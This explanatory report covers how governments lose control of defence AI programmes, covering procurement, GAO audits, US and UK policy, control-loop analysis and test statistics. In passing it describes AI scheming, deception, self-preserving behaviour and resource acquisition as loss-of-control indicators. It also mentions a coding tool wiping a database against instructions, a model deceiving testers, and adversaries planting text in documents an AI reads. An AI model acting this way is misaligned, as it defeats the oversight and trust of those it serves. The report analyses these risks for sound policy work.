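# How governments lose control of defence AI programmes, and what procurement and engineering can do about it

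## What it takes to control a defence AI programme

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that find or follow targets, in intelligence tools that sift images and reports, and in decision-support systems that suggest a course of action to a commander. A defence AI programme is the government's work of specifying, funding, testing, fielding (putting into operational use) and eventually retiring such a system. These systems differ from older military software because they contain a model, a trained component whose behaviour comes from learned numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Many of the models now in military use are commercial products that their makers also sell to civilian customers. Several organisations, some of them outside the chain of command, can therefore change a system.

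### The parties, and what each can change

A hypothetical army tool reads patrol reports and drone images and ranks the objects in them, such as a truck under a tree line or a new antenna on a roof, so that an intelligence analyst knows where to look first. The tool fires no weapons, but on a busy shift it ranks 400 objects and the analyst has time to open only the top 40, so the rest go unseen. The government owns the reports, the images and the analysts' past judgements. A contractor's platform gathers these, passes them to a commercial model that handles both text and pictures, and displays the ranking. The model runs in a government cloud, which is data-centre capacity that a cloud company reserves for official customers.

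Six parties have a hand in this tool.

| Party | What it can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Policy on what AI may do, the budget, the decision to continue or stop | At any time, but slowly |
| Programme office (the team that runs the purchase) | The requirement, the acceptance tests, the contract | Freely before signature; afterwards by negotiation or at a price |
| Supplier (the company that develops the model) | The weights, what the model refuses to do, the terms of use, which versions stay on offer | Before the programme exists, and again with every new version |
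| Integrator (the company that builds the model into the platform) | Standing instructions to the model, data feeds, cut-offs, the screen, the logs | During development and at each software update |
| Cloud host | Servers, network, access rights, the model versions it makes available | Throughout operation, sometimes within minutes |
| Operating unit | Local settings, which reports go in, how far analysts rely on the ranking, whether to sort by hand | Only after fielding |

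Contracts differ, and one company may fill two of these roles, but the timing tends to disadvantage the buyer. The programme office has the most power before it signs, when it knows least about how the model behaves on its own data. By the time the unit has found out, the office's main recourse is a contract amendment. The supplier made the most consequential choices (what to train on and what to refuse) before the army had written a requirement. The ministry can retire the tool, but the supplier can also retire the model version it depends on.

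Some governments have begun to assign responsibility for defence AI. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a directive on dependable AI, defence organisations consult a Responsible AI Senior Officer, assign roles, and identify the AI applications they are using, developing and planning. AI systems bought from outside must meet the same standards, according to a written answer by the minister Luke Pollard, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon points out that the ministry's further guidance follows a system's life cycle because risks and duties change as the system ages. Such rules establish who in the ministry is responsible for a system, but they do not give the ministry control over a supplier's model weights.

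### Control as a loop

Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out whether anyone is really in charge of an arrangement like this one. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches the method, which looks for hazards without starting from component failures. Older methods divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the figures. They work well enough for electromechanical equipment, but they miss accidents in which every component works as specified.

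One of Leveson and Thomas's cases involves Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. In their analysis, no component failed. The pilot had the authority to fire and a working trigger, but he lacked a correct understanding of the system he was commanding.

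STPA describes such situations as loops. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions by some procedure, based on what it believes about the process. (Engineers call those beliefs a "process model", which is unrelated to an AI model.) Loops can be stacked. For example, the analyst directs the army tool, a commander directs the analyst, and the ministry directs the programme office. An STPA diagram places controllers with more authority higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. The diagram shows only that a path for commands exists, without assuming that anyone obeys them.

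A controller therefore needs four things: authority over the process, a correct picture of it, a command channel that works, and feedback. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who study safety management in nuclear power, give a similar list of necessary conditions: a system model, observability, controllability, and a preference function, which is a way of telling better outcomes from worse. The first three correspond to the picture, the feedback and the channel. The preference function only partly covers authority, because a ministry may know which outcome it prefers but have no right to insist on it. This matters a good deal when the ministry uses a commercial model.

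The analysis has four steps: naming the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, drawing the control structure, asking how each control action could do harm, and working out why that might happen. For the army tool, the loss might be a failed mission, and the hazard a ranking that puts an important object below the analyst's cutoff.

Much of the value comes from asking what the controller would have to know to carry out each responsibility. For example, a unit that must go back to sorting by hand when the ranking turns bad has to know when that has happened. The screen cannot show this, because it displays only the top 40 objects and the important ones are missing from it. Somebody has to open a sample from further down the list, and the unit probably has neither the software function nor the staff time to do that unless the programme office asked for it in the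 requirement.

Drawing the structure can immediately expose other faults. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it, and several controllers who can send conflicting commands to one component with no way of noticing. The army tool could easily have all of these. The analyst who sees strange rankings cannot alter the model, and the supplier, who can, may not be cleared to see the reports that caused them. The integrator and the cloud host can each push an update on the same night.

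Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to systems that contain AI. They list four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is not needed, gives it at the wrong moment, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. The command to switch off the army tool can go wrong in all four ways. A unit may never give it, may give it when the tool is working, may give it an hour after the bad ranking has shaped a patrol route, or may leave the tool off for weeks after the repair. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause the most trouble, because an AI system can act much faster than the people who supervise it.

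### Where the loop breaks

Their detailed analysis covers one simple arrangement, a human controller over a process that contains AI, and it sets aside management layers and hostile outsiders. Extending the loop to suppliers, allied states and intruders goes beyond what they examined, but the extension is natural and distinguishes between losses of control that people often conflate.

A ministry that cannot steer what gets built lacks authority. The supplier shaped the model for its whole market, and the programme office had no contract through which to object. Failure to predict what a system will do comes from an incomplete picture of it. The office tried the tool on the objects it could think of, but no test programme covers everything a battlefield will produce.

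In a hijacking, an outside party attacks the channel and the feedback to make the system serve that party's purposes. An adversary might plant a sentence in a document it expects the army tool to read, or arrange vehicles so that the drone images are misleading. The ministry still has its authority and may fully understand the design, but it has lost exclusive use of its command path.

A programming error is a fault in the code, configuration or training set-up that was not caused by an attacker. Every large system has such errors. They lead to a loss of control when the government learns of them late or cannot correct the fielded tool before the damage is done.

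When a component comes from a supplier, the army and the company both have a claim to control it. The company may set a use restriction, a limit on what its model may do, either in the contract or by training the model to refuse. Such restrictions lay behind the 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and the AI company Anthropic. If the supplier leaves, the army has no one to repair the component or produce a new version. An allied state's government can also have control, because it can order the company to stop, and the army's contract with the company does not bind that government.

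### Two definitions, and where they start

Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" in a narrower sense than this. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, defines it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The paper covers only general-purpose AI, mainly language models and the agents built on them, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps without approval of each step. Using a technique from intelligence work, it proposes seven warning indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training instilled by mistake, and drift in behaviour over time.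 Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, through findings confined to research and then scattered incidents in real use, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, instead grades loss of control by its outcome. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be stopped only with costly effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The dividing line between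 the first two is an economic cost of about $1.4bn, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US assessment that set thresholds for national-level events.

The IST levels track how far the evidence and the breakdown have progressed, while the Apollo grades measure damage, and a defence ministry could use both. The IST definition is more practical for an operator because a programme office can turn "prevent, constrain, or revert" directly into requirements and tests. The Apollo scale is weaker for military use because Stix and colleagues used a single cost estimate for both axes, so a brief disaster and a long nuisance of equal cost get the same position. They concede that money may not be the perfect measure. If the army tool ranked a vehicle 41st and that vehicle later killed a patrol, the scale would record very little damage because the loss in dollars would be small.

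Both start with a system escaping its operator's control. Other official wording does too, but it varies in strictness. Stix and colleagues compare the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with the International AI Safety Report, which requires that systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and that no clear path back exists. A coding tool that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions would count as loss of control under the EU code but not under the report.

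The word "anyone's" matters to a ministry because a model that its supplier can retrain, restrict or switch off is under someone's control, even if the ministry cannot control it. The IST wording raises the same question of whose constraints apply. If the supplier authorised one set of constraints and the army believes it bought another, the model can stay within the supplier's constraints and still fail to meet the army's.

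### When the system works as its maker intends

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control always belongs to a particular party at a particular level, and one party can have it while another has lost it in the same situation. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. Chin and colleagues cite a military definition of control as a commander's authority over subordinate organisations, or over others "not normally under his command". A software company is one of those others, and unless the law provides otherwise, the commander has only the authority over it that the contract gives.

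Ordinary machines already behave this way. In one of Leveson and Thomas's cases, a car-rental firm in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When cars were parked on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, which disabled the cars as intended, and the ferry service stopped until it had found enough tow trucks. In another case, software stopped pilots from engaging thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, until it detected a landing. The protection was sensible, but somebody other than the crew had built it into the one control they needed when the wheels hydroplaned on a very wet runway. The software did not detect the landing, and the aircraft ran off the end.

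Loss of control here means a state in which the responsible government can no longer direct, predict, exclusively command, repair or continue to operate an AI system it depends on. This covers disputes over contract terms as well as machines that resist shutdown. Defence has never limited the term to runaway machines. In the US documents that Stix and colleagues collected, it also covers an adversary taking over a weapon, compromised information, near-misses in air combat and interference with command and control. Stix and colleagues warn, however, that loose usage invites false alarms and, after them, disbelief. The remedies also differ, since a better contract does nothing about a model that deceives its testers. For these reasons, the definition is based on the effect on the government, and the loop keeps the causes separate.

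Suppose the supplier of the army tool's model releases a version that refuses any task resembling target selection, and the cloud host installs it overnight. The next morning's ranking omits 30 objects. The supplier's monitoring shows the model operating well within its limits, the company can still direct, modify or shut it down at any time, and the cost is far below $1.4bn. The analyst sees a shorter list than usual but cannot tell what is missing.

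## Steering what gets built

The supplier of the army tool's model could change the ranking overnight because the programme office had long since given up control of several decisions, some without noticing. A ministry shapes an AI system when it writes the requirement, signs the contract, chooses training data, accepts the product and permits forces to use it. A company can end up making any of these decisions, or nobody may make them at all.

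### From requirement to permission

When a ministry buys a tank, it writes a requirement and the manufacturer designs to it. When it buys a commercial AI model, the supplier has already trained the model for customers who want help with code and contracts, so the programme office writes a requirement around what the product can do, or sometimes writes none. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, separates purchases that an agency directs from purchases that vendors drive. If a contractor adds a ranking function to software that the army already licenses, the contractor's brochure may be the first description of what the function should do.

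The programme office has even less say over training data. If few of the supplier's training pictures show vehicles from above, through haze, the model will be weak on the images the army needs it to read. The office can pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on the army's own examples, but it cannot remove what the model has already learned. The army's examples may also mislead the model, because analysts opened only the objects that an earlier ranking showed them, and the records contain no judgement on the trucks that nobody opened. A model trained on those records will tend to overlook similar trucks.

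The contract settles how the government may use the system and what it may find out about how the system was built and tested. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* gives a civilian example from the GAO report. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share certain map-based model outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it awarded the contract. An army in the same position could not pass its rankings to an allied unit. Weak inspection rights do more lasting damage, because without access to training records or the supplier's own test results, the office can judge the model only by its outputs, and the supplier has little reason to share those records after the contract is signed.

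Acceptance tests compare the product with the requirement, so a vague requirement produces a test that almost anything can pass. Government also needs people who can design tests for learned components and interpret the results. GAO lists access to experts among the six main difficulties in buying AI, along with data and intellectual property rights, slow traditional contracting, requirements, testing and price. An office without experts will accept the supplier's or integrator's evaluation, and may not know what that evaluation left out.

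A government can lose control even of the decision to field a system, although no company can give that permission. A software update may add a function without anyone who has the authority to refuse it ever reviewing it. A ministry also cannot withdraw permission for a system it does not know it has. In a 2022 review of the Pentagon's AI strategies, GAO also asked the department to improve its process for keeping an inventory of AI.

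A newer Pentagon rule shows what such record-keeping could look like. The instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. AI services approved for this work must let designated officials audit and monitor their use. The rule covers AI that helps programmers, so it would not by itself produce a list of the models inside targeting or intelligence tools.

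### What the auditors found

For several years, GAO has reported gaps in how the Pentagon buys AI. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had issued no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, although many of its organisations were already acquiring, developing or using the technology, FEDweek reported. Later that year GAO found that the department had not assigned responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce, according to FEDweek. Without a definition of its AI workforce, a department will have trouble working out how many more specialists it needs. GAO lists a related recommendation on workforce planning as only partially addressed.

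For a report of 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed 10 officials on 10 weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects under way, and compared their answers with six responsible-AI tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least initial steps towards the tenets, and that six officials had identified risks in operational use. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

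The four misaligned requirements matter most for steering, because the contract and the acceptance test both follow from the requirement. However, ten projects cannot represent three hundred, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which has less force than a department instruction, so an official could ignore them without breaking a rule.

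From 2023, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teams apply the tenets, was authorised to fill 10 posts. It had filled three by February 2026, and GAO expected little improvement. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, one on staffing and the other on the duties and meetings of its oversight body, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

The department also fell behind its own timetable for responsible AI. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in its 2022 implementation plan remained incomplete. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post on the same audit, compares this completion rate of about 55% with the department's targets of 56% by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of fiscal year 2026. The completion rate is also weak evidence about the systems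 themselves. According to the post, GAO found that the responsible office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether the department was implementing responsible AI, so a published policy and a working safeguard would each have counted as one completed task.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon does have a formal gate, a senior review, for autonomous weapons. The rules are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). All US weapons go through testing, reviews and management oversight, and the Department of Defense describes the senior review as an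 extra step for autonomous ones.

| Step | Who decides | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Does the weapon need a senior review? | The organisation proposing it, with advice from a Pentagon working group | Whether it selects and engages targets itself, and whether an exemption applies |
| Approval before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether the design leaves room for appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within set limits of time and area, and guards against unintended attacks; the test plan; a preliminary legal review |
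| Approval before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Test results, operator training, doctrine and a completed legal review |
| Waiver | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need; the legal review still applies |

The early approval is valuable because it comes while the design is still easy to change. The directive also calls for new testing when a system later changes, including when machine learning alters its behaviour.

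Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen, and supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These exemptions have confused even specialists. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an army colonel who was developing counter-drone technology before the 2023 revision. He believed the policy forbade uses of autonomy that it expressly exempted from review. Such misreadings can hold back systems the policy was never meant to stop, and they give its opponents an argument for scrapping it.

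It is hard to establish how often the senior review has been used. Around the time of the revision, Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement implying that no programme had yet needed it. The outlet said this could mean either that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or that any that did had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. These reports are more than three years old, and outsiders cannot observe the review process.

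The larger gap concerns systems that are not weapons. The army tool only ranks objects, so if a commander attacks the top-ranked object, a person has selected the target and the tool needed no senior review. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, identifies a regulatory gap for AI in target development. He thinks the usual test, whether a human is "in the loop", makes matters worse because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, for example, is in the loop if the process is the whole journey, but only supervises if the process is managing speed and distance. DiNapoli would have the Pentagon ask instead whether people keep meaningful control, established at different stages of development and use, which would extend the question back to the requirement.

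CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to achieve a similar result by having the Pentagon treat the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Either change would bring many commercial models under review for the first time, and reviewing them would take more staff than the audits suggest the Pentagon has. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update to the definitions.

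On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, so that it keeps pace with AI. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the department would mitigate them if the new version accelerated fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline fell on 3 September. No revised text has appeared in public reporting, so the January 2023 version is the last one known to be in force.

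### JSP 936

British policy is based on which organisation uses the AI rather than on a class of weapon. JSP 936 (a Joint Service Publication) applies to AI throughout defence, so it would cover the army tool from the beginning even though the tool does not fire anything. Part 1 of a JSP contains direction that staff must follow, and Part 2 contains guidance. JSP 936 puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, which concern human-centred design, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability.

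First, the heads of the defence organisations appoint the Responsible AI Senior Officers. After a team has consulted its officer, assigned roles and identified the application, the project still needs the usual approvals. Officials must approve the spending, and those accountable for safety must accept the safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. If the system is a weapon, lawyers review it under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful.

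An American autonomous weapon goes to three named officials outside the service that wants it, whereas a British team deals first with a senior officer in its own organisation. The British arrangement covers far more systems, and the officer is close enough to a project to influence its requirement. But the officer's organisation wants the capability, so the officer may find it awkward to refuse.

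The ministry issued Part 1 in November 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the senior officers' own report, covers progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice. A self-assessment cannot replace an outside audit, and Britain would benefit from a project survey like GAO's, even a small one.

### The case for speed

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 so that somebody outside the buying organisations would judge whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that much of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300m a year. With half the staff, the office still has the same legal duties,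 including helping to decide whether major weapons have had adequate operational testing before full-rate production. The effect on AI programmes is unclear, but older testing experience helps least with them.

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon went further and committed to becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", with AI in use from campaign planning to the kill chain. The strategy calls for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon also seeks contracts that allow all lawful uses, the demand behind the dispute with Anthropic. Under the 30-day aim, the army tool's programme office would have about a month to obtain a new version, test it on the army's own images and decide whether to accept it.

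Hegseth argued for this in a speech that month. He said the department's staffing and committee cycles take months and years, while military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. In that race, he said, the national-security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want from it. The Joint Staff gives a related reason in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the Joint Staff envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries may, according to the doctrine, require completely autonomous systems. The Joint Staff also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told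 Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Counter-drone defence is the strongest case for haste. A base is exposed to drones while it waits for permission to use a jammer, and a second safety review of an identical jammer adds no protection. A Pentagon memorandum of autumn 2026, summarised in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, instructs officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse earlier approvals and test data. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to a joint task force. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The memorandum does not authorise officials to break the law or compromise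 safety. Secretary Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The memorandum's limit on repeat safety reviews is a weak point for AI. It bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An engineer can usually tell whether a radio jammer's configuration has changed. But a new version of an AI model may behave noticeably differently under the same name and interface, and someone has to decide whether the change is material before anyone has tested the new version.

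Checking Hegseth's comparison also requires measuring both the harm from delay and the harm from imperfect alignment. Delay does real harm, though it is seldom measured in public. The harm from imperfect alignment is even harder to estimate, because the department has no measure of whether its responsible-AI policy works, and three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether their systems would be monitored. Hegseth may be right about a given weapon, but the department lacks the data to check whether he is right in general.

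Organisational changes are bringing testing closer to the people who want the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027 and to try out an acquisition process built around rapid testing and fielding. One joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Combining these jobs should shorten the time between a soldier's complaint and a software fix. But it also gives the unit testing a system a stake in deploying it, the conflict of interest that the 1983 office was meant to avoid. A Senate bill would take a different approach by giving a similar command its own operational test authority, though support in Congress looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's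 *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Expertise or control

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that governments keep rearranging these institutions because no arrangement maximises both expertise and control. Private companies produce most military AI innovation. In the paper's account, a state controls this innovation when it prevents shirking (companies making too little effort) and slippage (companies developing or using the technology in ways the state does not want). Strict control reduces the expertise that made the companies worth hiring, while loose control leaves the state with little say. Officials therefore become dissatisfied with whichever arrangement they have and reform it.

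Two pressures determine how governments control defence AI programmes. Rapid technological change makes private expertise more valuable, and rivalry between powers makes control more urgent. Combinations of these pressures lead to four types of control.

| Type of control | What the state does | When the theory expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own resources with those of companies | Both pressures moderate |
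| Soft regulation | Relies on guidelines and a few flexible contract terms, without enforcement | Technological change dominates |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds the expertise in-house, so that it can do without the companies | Rivalry dominates |
| Hard regulation | Sets binding rules, monitors companies and punishes breaches | Both pressures strong |

Johansen and Kruck trace US policy on autonomous weapons over several decades and find that all four types prevailed in turn, in the order of the table. Their evidence is systematic, and they test their explanation against rival accounts based on institutional habits and domestic politics. But it covers only one country and one kind of weapon, and they chose the United States because both pressures should be strong there. They expect some trade-off in every advanced democratic military power, but it is an open question whether the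 same sequence would appear in Britain or France.

France is trying something like the collaborative type at a time when both pressures are strong. In 2024 it set up a ministry agency for defence AI, which oversees an agreement with the French company Mistral for models, software and services. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute, presents this as a way to reduce dependence on other countries. The study relies mainly on government statements and press reports, so it is better evidence of what France intends than of what it has achieved. The ministry can call in a domestic supplier more easily, but that supplier may also have built its models before the ministry set its requirement.

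The theory fits American policy in 2026 only in part. It holds that fast technology and intense rivalry should produce hard rules for companies. The Pentagon has pressed its suppliers harder over terms of use, but it has also relaxed the checks on its own programmes. Johansen and Kruck examine control over companies, and a ministry can gain that control while losing its ability to steer the system. Even if a supplier accepts the ministry's authority by agreeing to every lawful use, the ministry may not know what the model will do when a unit uses it.

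### Pressure from war

War might loosen these checks further. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers. One of its three hypotheses is that such wars increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI. The paper uses "loss of control" in the narrower sense of AI escaping its operators' control, but its argument applies directly to decisions about fielding AI.

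Urgency and scarce resources may make a government more willing to deploy a capable AI system before it is safe. In a long war, a weakened state may also use AI to replace missing intelligence or coordination staff, which gives the AI more information and power. Failures may also be harder to notice, attribute and stop on a battlefield full of different AI systems and people, especially if leaders rush to deploy AI because they expect a decisive advantage.

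Kempkey and colleagues give reasons to doubt each step. Commanders themselves prefer weapons that behave predictably, and a safer system may perform almost as well. AI could support officials without replacing them, and AI-based monitoring could make failures easier to see. The argument also assumes that smaller states and armed groups will obtain highly capable systems, and nobody can predict when that would happen.

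They call this the most speculative of their hypotheses and decline to put numbers on it, because numbers would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The Pentagon's changes fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, because the United States is a great power, its officials cite rivalry at least as often as any current war, and the cut to the test office came during an ordinary budget drive. The April targeting doctrine would be a better test, since the Pentagon approved it around the time of the war with Iran. But a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revisions to a multi-year process, and Bloomberg could not establish whether they reflected lessons from that war.

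## Predicting what a system will do

Officials rely heavily on test results when they approve a system, but passing a test shows less about a learned model than it appears to. A tool that passes every trial, has no faulty code and has not been hacked can still do something in the field that nobody intended and no test revealed. Engineers can estimate how much of this behaviour a test could have missed if they can define what counts as a failure, but they often cannot define it for agents, which choose their own steps.

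### Why a tested model can still surprise its owner

The army tool's model learned what counts as a truck from labelled example images, not from a definition written by an engineer. During training, a computer adjusted the model's weights until its answers matched the labels, but many different sets of weights would have matched them equally well. Suppose most of the trucks in those images had crossed a field and left tracks. A model that responds to the truck's shape and one that responds to the tracks would both score well in training. Both would also pass an acceptance test if the programme office drew its test images from the same collection. The difference would appear only when the models were shown a truck without tracks, such as one parked on tarmac.

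The office probably could not tell which of the two models it had bought by inspecting the weights. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note that the models inside AI weapons are partly opaque, so auditors may not be able to tell with much confidence what a decision depended on. They also describe brittleness, a rapid fall in performance when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

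Broad training data does not fully solve this. In one of their examples, engineers train a weapon on many kinds of landscape but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. After each round, they keep the adjustments that helped there. The weapon may then perform worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images, because nobody measured how the adjustments affected its performance there.

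The US Air Force had a similar problem with an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021 in remarks reported by Patrick Tucker for Defense One. The program had worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to perhaps 25%. According to Simpson, the program's own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He was speaking informally and didn't give the number of trials, so the 25% is a rough figure. The gap matters for the army tool because the confidence score on the analyst's screen comes from the same weights as the ranking and can stay high when the ranking is wrong.

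### What a clean test proves

Suppose the programme office tests the army tool on past shifts. In each trial, the tool ranks 400 objects, and the trial fails if an object that mattered ranks below 40th, the analyst's cut-off. The office runs *n* trials, sees no failures, and wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

Let *p* be the chance that any one ranking fails. If the trials are independent and equally likely to fail, the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the office rules out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out is therefore the value of *p* for which

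(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the office can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

With 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If units across the army run 10,000 rankings a month, the test result is still compatible with up to about 10 failures a month. The true rate may be much lower, and could be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the office would see 3,000 clean trials at most one time in twenty.

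| Clean trials | Bound if field inputs resemble the tests | Failures compatible with the test, per 10,000 uses | Bound if 5% of field inputs are of an untested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | about 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | about 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | about 5.0% |

Large tests take a lot of work because somebody has to determine the right answers. To score 3,000 rankings of 400 objects, analysts would have to judge 1.2 million objects. At 30 seconds each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or more than five years for one person. Checking only the objects that the tool ranked low would save the office little time, because those are 90% of the total.

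A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 16 failures a month in this example. If the supplier corrects the failure by training the model further, the office cannot count the other 2,999 trials as evidence about the retrained model, because further training can change its answers on images that it previously handled well. The count has to start again from zero. The same applies to every new version, which makes the Pentagon's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days hard to reconcile with a large test.

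The independence assumption is also easy to violate. If the office takes its 3,000 trials from 30 drone flights, the 100 rankings from each flight have the same weather, terrain and camera. In the extreme case, where all 100 succeed or fail together, the office has only 30 independent trials and its bound is close to 10%.

### When the field differs from the test

The bound says nothing about inputs unlike those in the test. Suppose 5% of what the tool receives in the field is of an untested kind, such as vehicles under a new pattern of camouflage net. For the other 95% the office has its bound of 0.1%. For the untested 5% it has no evidence, so it cannot rule out that the tool fails every time. The overall bound is then

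0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

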